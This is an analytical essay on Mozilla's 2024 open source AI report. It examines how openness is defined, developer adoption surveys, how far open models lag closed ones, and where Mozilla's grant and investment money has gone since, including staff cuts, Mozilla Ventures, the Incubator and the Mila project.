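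In 2026, *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, published *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence* by François and colleagues, which continued the work begun at the convening. They again declined to list requirements. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, Surman, one of the co-authors, describes openness as a gradient because a system can have open weights but closed data, or open code with little documentation. Legal scholars have moved in the same direction. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) propose replacing "open source AI" with "open spectrum AI".

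A gradient is better for describing a model because it shows exactly what is missing. But deciding whether a company deserves to call its model open source, or whether a law should exempt that model from some rule, requires a threshold. A gradient also makes it easier for a company to release only the part it has least to lose by sharing and take credit for openness, which is the kind of marketing Widder and colleagues complained about.

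Mozilla uses both approaches. In its *State of Open Source AI*, "open" means that people can download the weights, unless Mozilla says otherwise. But Mozilla applied the Open Source Initiative's stricter test when it found that none of 16 notable releases met the data requirement. That requirement comes from the 2024 definition, although Mozilla printed the ten points of the older software definition next to the result, and those don't cover training data. Fully open models exist, including Olmo and a Swiss model that Mozilla praises in the same publication, but they aren't among the 16.

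### What had come true by 2026?

The part of Mozilla's argument about competition has held up much better than the part about inspection. In 2024, Surman and colleagues wrote that open source generative AI had not reached the mainstream. Version 1.1 of *The State of Open Source AI*, from September 2026, reports that 79% of surveyed developers use open models and 71% use closed ones. Half use both, so for many of them open models supplement closed ones rather than replace them.

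The research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers in May 2026, according to Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*. Some of Mozilla's figures come from smaller groups, such as the 954 professional developers in its comparison of companies by size. The three groups (open only, closed only and both) add up to 100%, which suggests that Mozilla left out developers who use neither. The respondents also all build software, so their habits are little evidence about the consumers Mozilla wanted to give better choices.

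Open models reach production, meaning real use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla blames a lack of good tools rather than a lack of capability, and the survey partly supports this. Only 17% of respondents said that open models did not perform well enough, while 24% mentioned maintenance and 23% the complexity of running them. But the most common complaint, at 27%, was the cost of computing and infrastructure, the obstacle that Widder and colleagues had emphasised. Mozilla notes that developers who gave up on open models did not cite cost more often than those who stayed, which is a fair point about why people leave but doesn't explain why others never start using them.

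Developers also used open models heavily on OpenRouter, a service that gives them access to many models through one account. In August 2026, eight of its ten most used models had open weights. OpenRouter probably overstates their popularity, because its figures leave out everyone who goes directly to OpenAI or another provider. In July, Mozilla estimated that open models accounted for about a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue. Low prices are good for users, but they make it unclear who will pay to train the next open model.

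Chinese companies built seven of those eight models, whereas none of the open models that Surman and colleagues named in 2024 was Chinese. The competition came mostly from large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek rather than from the small teams and community projects that Mozilla hoped to help. The weights still give users some independence from these companies. When DeepSeek raised its prices in August, a customer could in principle have moved to another firm hosting the same model, which isn't possible with a closed model that only its owner offers.

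Mozilla has a stake in these findings. It funds open source AI, and Mozilla.ai makes the kind of developer tools that the survey found lacking. *Mozilla and Mistral* (Downes, 2026) describes Mozilla's September 2026 agreement to offer a Mistral model in Firefox's AI panel. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote in the introduction that "A case that hides its weak points is an advertisement." To its credit, Mozilla published several results that hurt its case, including the production gap and the missing data.

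Independent figures support the claim that open models are close behind, but the size of the gap depends on the test. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks AI models can complete from METR, a nonprofit that tests them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average lag of four months on its general index of capability, up from three in an earlier analysis. The lag was longer on two of the specialised tests in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which include results up to October 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

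| Source | What it measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
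| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |

Four months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the gap in general ability, but it is too low for some kinds of work. The difference between public and private tests suggests that some open models do better on familiar questions than on new ones. Mozilla itself reports that closed models are clearly ahead in professional work such as writing reports. Anthropic's Fable 5 led Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by 92 points in this work on an Elo scale like the one used in chess. Under the usual formula, experts would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. None of these comparisons covers models released after October 2026, and the gap can change with every major release.

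People outside Mozilla have also noticed the improvement. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote for the research firm SemiAnalysis that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

A short lag between open and closed models is good for competition but strengthens the safety objection to open models. If open models are six or seven months behind in cyber capabilities, defenders have about half a year to prepare before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones, and its developer won't be able to withdraw it.

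## How did the report reframe Mozilla's funding, and where has the money gone since?

In February 2024 Mozilla made openness its guiding principle. Three months earlier, *Trustworthy AI Funding Principles* (Alotta, Byrd and colleagues, 2023) had listed open source eighth of ten in its advice to other funders. The Mozilla Foundation published that advice to share what it had learned from more than four years of making grants.

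### Grants for a movement

Alotta and colleagues wrote that Mozilla invests "in movements alongside markets", and most of their advice is about movements. They told funders to assume that AI affects the causes they already support, such as racial or climate justice. They also advised funders to look beyond Silicon Valley and treat the people most affected by AI as experts on it. One of their examples was Countering Tenant Screening, a project that collects the reports landlords buy about prospective tenants and looks for discrimination in the algorithms behind them.

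They also advised funders to work together, think long-term, pay for ordinary running costs as well as new projects, and accept that many projects will fail. In 2022 Mozilla funded a group called AI Forensics to build a tool for detecting what TikTok hides from its users, before anyone knew how useful it would be. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the group found that TikTok had blocked international content for everyone in Russia. This is a good argument for taking risks, but all ten case studies are success stories, so a reader can't tell how often such projects fail.

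On open source, Alotta and colleagues suggested that funders encourage or even require grantees to release their tools under open licences. But in their own example, Mozilla put a community's rights ahead of openness. Te Hiku Media, a small radio station in New Zealand, looks after the largest collection of recorded speech in Māori. It wrote a licence that lets others use the data only for projects that benefit Māori people, which does not meet the strict definition of open source.

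### Three totals for the same work

Mozilla published three easily confused figures for its spending on this work. Mozilla Foundation (2023) introduced the principles as lessons from "five years and $75 million of trustworthy AI grantmaking". In the same post, it reported providing over $20 million in grants on five continents. Alotta and colleagues wrote that Mozilla invested about $20 million a year in philanthropy and advocacy related to trustworthy AI.

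Most likely, the $75 million covers whole programmes, including staff, campaigns and events, and the $20 million in grants is the part that went to recipients. If so, a little over a quarter of the money was grants in the ordinary sense. Spending the rest on campaigns or on running a fellowship is fine, but calling all of it "grantmaking" is misleading.

The tax records in ProPublica's *Mozilla Foundation* fit this reading. The Foundation spent about $134 million on everything from 2019 to 2023, so $75 million would be just over half. They also suggest that the annual figure describes only the later years, because in 2020 the Foundation's entire spending was $18.2 million. (The launch post mentions a $200 million commitment as well, but Mozilla made that pledge jointly with other organisations.)

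### What the 2024 report promised

The report's last chapter lists five next steps for Mozilla:

1. Shift the public story about AI away from the quarrel between optimists and doomers.
2. Make open source generative AI more trustworthy, and mainstream.
3. Give consumers real choices, through Mozilla's products and its buyer's guide.
4. "Invest in the trustworthy + open source AI ecosystem."
5. Help regulators write practical rules and put them into effect.

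Under the fourth step, Surman and colleagues argued that no single organisation can be a counterweight to big tech, "but a community can". Mozilla would therefore keep expanding its investments in and grants to start-ups, open source projects and nonprofits that build trustworthy AI. With enough resources, they wrote, this ecosystem could challenge the big companies and push AI in a better direction.

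The report treats start-ups, open source projects and nonprofits as one force, although they need different things from a funder. A start-up has to earn money eventually, and its owners can sell it to one of the companies it was supposed to challenge. An open source project may need years of paid maintenance, and a nonprofit that investigates algorithms may never have anything to sell. Mozilla can reasonably support all three, but the report doesn't discuss how to divide the money among them.

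The report gives several sums for money already invested or awarded, which the table sorts by type. The size of the Ventures fund comes from *Financing an Open Internet*, an account of Mozilla's finances by its chief financial officer and chief operating officer, Muhlheim and Plohman.

| Type of funding | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Money for Mozilla's own company | Mozilla.ai | $30 million, announced in March 2023 |
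| Investment in outside companies | Start-ups backed by Mozilla Ventures | $4 million by early 2024, from a fund of $35 million |
| Technical grants | Projects in the Mozilla Technology Fund, the Data Futures Lab and related programmes | $1.3 million committed in 2023 |
| Education grants | Universities in the Responsible Computing Challenge | $2.7 million |

Surman and colleagues gave no future budget and did not say how Mozilla would divide its money between investments and grants. Their promise to "continue to expand" had no starting figure or target, so it would be hard to tell whether Mozilla had kept it.

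Some of the past figures are uncertain too. The main text gives the $2.7 million as the total the Responsible Computing Challenge had awarded, while the appendix gives it as the amount for 2023 alone. The programme was already several years old, so one of the two is probably wrong. Surman and colleagues wrote that Mozilla had "invested" $30 million in Mozilla.ai, but Muhlheim and Plohman wrote that it had "committed" the money, which could mean paying it out over several years.

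The table's figures make grants look smaller than they were. The two grant programmes it lists total $4 million, but according to Muhlheim and Plohman, the Foundation spent $17.2 million in 2023 on what they call leadership development through grantmaking, which includes its fellows and award winners. It spent another $6.2 million on campaigns and events and $2.6 million on research. Surman and colleagues described the fellowships at length but did not say how much they cost.

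The report keeps some of the movement-building side of the *Principles*. A sentence about AI being relevant to any organisation that works on human rights, climate justice, LGBTQ+ rights or racial justice appears word for word in both documents, which Lindsey Dodson co-wrote. In the report, however, it is part of the advice to civil society groups and their funders, not part of Mozilla's own five steps. Open source became more prominent, going from one of ten principles to two of the five headings.

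### The staff cuts

In November 2024, nine months after the report, the Foundation cut about 30% of its staff. Engadget's *Mozilla Foundation cuts 30 percent of its staff* (2024) reported that the advocacy and global programmes divisions would close, citing an internal email from executive director Nabiha Syed. The advocacy staff had run the campaigns that Mozilla counted among its successes with consumers.

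Mozilla disputed that it was giving up advocacy. Darmody (2024) reported in *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure* that a spokesman called advocacy "a central tenet" of the Foundation's work and said the Foundation was reconsidering its approach. He would not say how many people had lost their jobs. An organisation can keep campaigning without a separate division for it, and Mozilla's companies had their own policy specialists. But the closure is hard to reconcile with the report's fifth step, in which Mozilla said it was increasing its resources for helping policymakers.

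ProPublica lists J. Bob Alotta as the Foundation's senior vice-president for global programmes in 2024 and Ashley Boyd as its senior vice-president for global advocacy. Mozilla therefore closed divisions led by two people who had worked on both the 2020 paper and the 2024 report. One of them was also the first author of the *Principles*.

The Foundation was not short of money. Although it spent $4 million more than it received in 2024, it had made a surplus of almost $25 million the year before and still had net assets of $117.5 million. Its official reason for the reorganisation was that it wanted more "agility and impact", a reason general enough to apply to almost any reorganisation.

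### Mozilla.ai and Mozilla Ventures

Mozilla.ai has moved from language models to tools for people who build software with AI. In early 2024, Surman and colleagues described a company working on small, specialised models that subject experts could adapt to their needs. Muhlheim and Plohman later wrote that it was still recruiting, had no revenue and was working on exploratory projects for developers and hobbyists. After that, it concentrated on tools such as any-llm, which lets developers switch between models from different companies without rewriting their programs. It also took over llamafile, which began elsewhere in Mozilla. The change fits Mozilla's later view that open models are held back more by a lack of good tools than by a lack of ability, although any-llm also works with closed models.

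Mozilla Ventures has stayed closer to its original plan. Its early investments included Fiddler AI, which helps companies monitor and explain their models; Truepic, which certifies that images are authentic; and Lelapa AI, a South African company that makes language tools for African languages. By the time Muhlheim and Plohman wrote, the fund had invested $12.7 million in 45 companies, or about $275,000 each. That is about three times the $4 million in the 2024 report, but the earlier figure may count only start-ups that focus on trustworthy AI. Mozilla is still the fund's only investor.

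### The Incubator and the Mila project

The Foundation started a new grant programme a year after the cuts. Mozilla Foundation's *Good tech needs more runway* (2025) announced an "experimental" Incubator for projects that have a working prototype but no secure way to keep going. The first four teams were from the US, France, Argentina and Paraguay. One of them, Code Carbon, helps developers measure and reduce the carbon footprint of their software, and the Argentine team's tool lets communities expose bias in language models. The teams receive a grant, coaching and introductions to other funders, and must work in the open.

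The next round was to be about AI and democracy, with $1 million in awards over 24 months. Ten projects would receive $50,000 each, and two of them would later receive another $250,000 each.

The Incubator combines the two approaches that Mozilla described in 2023 and 2024. Its geography and focus on communities come from the *Principles*, but its vocabulary is closer to a start-up investor's. Syed called the teams "startups", and the Foundation wants them to find "product/community fit", a variation on the product/market fit that investors look for. The funding is modest, and the Foundation said it would test the idea throughout 2026 before investing more.

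Mozilla put more money into a project with Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. Mozilla (2026) announced in September that it was providing an initial $5 million for software to help organisations run open models themselves. Hypertec, a Canadian computing company, added $1 million for the first year. Both amounts are in Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Mila and Mozilla announce plans to build open-source AI for businesses* (2026), so Mozilla's share is worth considerably less than US$5 million. The Canadian government also supports the project, but the announcement did not give an amount.

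The project has two parts. One is a public standard for how the pieces of an AI system connect, so that a user can replace any piece with a better one. The other is a working version that an organisation can install on its own machines. In Mozilla's example, a small manufacturer could have an assistant that searches its manuals and old project files without sending them to another company. Mila leads the technical work, and the partners expected to publish standards within six months, or by around March 2027. It is too early to judge whether anyone will adopt them.

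Mozilla calls this money an investment, but it is more like a large grant than a purchase of start-up shares, because Mila is a nonprofit and the software will be free. The word "investment" in Mozilla's announcements therefore doesn't reliably indicate the kind of funding.

The press release *Mozilla Data Collective Raises $5M to Scale a More Equitable Data Ecosystem* (2026) also announces outside funding for a newer Mozilla company, whose platform for sharing datasets by then covered more than 450 languages.

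### The $1.4 billion

In early 2026 several news sites reported a far larger sum. eWeek's *Mozilla's $1.4B AI Rebel Alliance Strategy* said Mozilla would "deploy" reserves of about $1.4 billion to back AI projects that have a social mission. PYMNTS's *Mozilla Recruits Partners to Take on AI Goliaths* described Mozilla as "tapping" the reserves for a similar purpose, and Techstrong.ai's *Mozilla mobilizes $1.4 billion rebel alliance to challenge AI giants* used the word "bankroll".

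In *Investing in a rebel alliance*, part of its annual "State of Mozilla" report, Mozilla expected to spend about $650 million in 2026 across all its companies and the Foundation. Roughly 80% was for core products such as Firefox and the email program Thunderbird. The other 20%, about $130 million or less than a tenth of the reserves, was for trustworthy open source AI.

Even the $130 million need not come out of reserves, because Mozilla's income from Firefox was $658.5 million in 2024, slightly more than it planned to spend on everything in 2026. Muhlheim and Plohman explained that since the end of 2022 Mozilla has invested its reserves to earn a return above inflation, while keeping enough cash available to get through bad years and pursue opportunities.

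Mozilla is partly to blame for the confusion because it wrote that it was "focusing our ~$1.4B in reserves, our brand and our people power" on the concentration of AI in a few companies. A hurried reader could easily take this as a spending commitment. Mozilla said more plainly in the introduction to the same report, *Doing for AI what we did for the web*, that it would continue to invest in Firefox and Thunderbird.

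The 20% is also a broad category that includes AI features in Mozilla's own products, investments in start-ups and developer tools, and grants and fellowships. Mozilla did not say how much each would receive. The outside "community" in the fourth step of the 2024 report must therefore receive less than $130 million, possibly much less.

### Grants and investment compared

The Foundation's latest tax filing, for 2024, shows total expenses of $41.2 million, about 35% of which went to pay, according to ProPublica. Grantable's *Mozilla Foundation*, a profile based on the same filing, lists 18 grants totaling $712,000, 81% less than in 2023. The average grant was about $40,000, roughly a seventh of what Mozilla Ventures typically invests in a company.

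Grantable's figures probably cover only part of Mozilla's support for others, so they don't show that the total fell by four-fifths. Grantable's figure for 2023 works out at about $3.8 million, far below the $17.2 million that Muhlheim and Plohman reported for grantmaking and fellowships that year. American nonprofits list grants to domestic organisations separately from payments to individuals and to recipients abroad, and Mozilla funds many fellows and foreign projects. Grants can also move from one year to another. The drop is large enough to suggest that American organisations received less in 2024, but not that all recipients did.

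A comparison over several years is less dramatic. Mozilla says it has invested $125 million in philanthropic programmes since 2020, almost twice the $35 million Ventures fund and the $30 million for Mozilla.ai combined. But the Foundation's total expenses from 2020 to 2024 were about $153 million, so the $125 million must include a good deal of staff time and other costs. If grants made up about a quarter of it, as in the 2023 figures, they would total roughly $30 million, about the same as Mozilla's commitment to Mozilla.ai.

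Grants also depend on Mozilla's companies, which paid the Foundation $18.6 million in royalties in 2023. Donors, other foundations and governments contributed another $7.8 million. The companies earn most of their money from search engines, chiefly Google, that pay for a place in Firefox. Mozilla is therefore using Google's money to fund alternatives to big technology companies, and a fall in search income would hurt both grants and investments.

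### Did the report move any money?

Very little of this spending can be traced to the 2024 report. Mozilla had set up Ventures and Mozilla.ai before the report came out, and Ventures has since expanded its investments with money from its original fund. The Foundation's expenses more than doubled between 2020 and 2023 but rose by only 3% in 2024, the year Mozilla promised to keep expanding.

The staff cuts are the clearest example of a change that followed the report but didn't result from it. The report didn't call for them, and they made parts of its plans harder to carry out. The arrival of a new executive director is a more obvious explanation.

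The Incubator is the most likely to be connected to the report. It supports the mix of start-ups and public interest projects that the fourth step describes, and Dodson, who co-wrote the report, spoke for it as the Foundation's director of global grants. But she had also co-written the *Principles*, which already recommended early, risky grants for open technology, so the Foundation could well have started the Incubator without the report.

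When explaining the Mila project, Mozilla cited its 2026 survey of developers, in which many teams struggled to put open models into use. Mozilla also had a commercial reason to spend more on AI. Muhlheim and Plohman wrote that it needed new revenue because of pressure on the browser market and a possible loss of Firefox income. That pressure would have pushed Mozilla towards AI products and start-ups even without the report.
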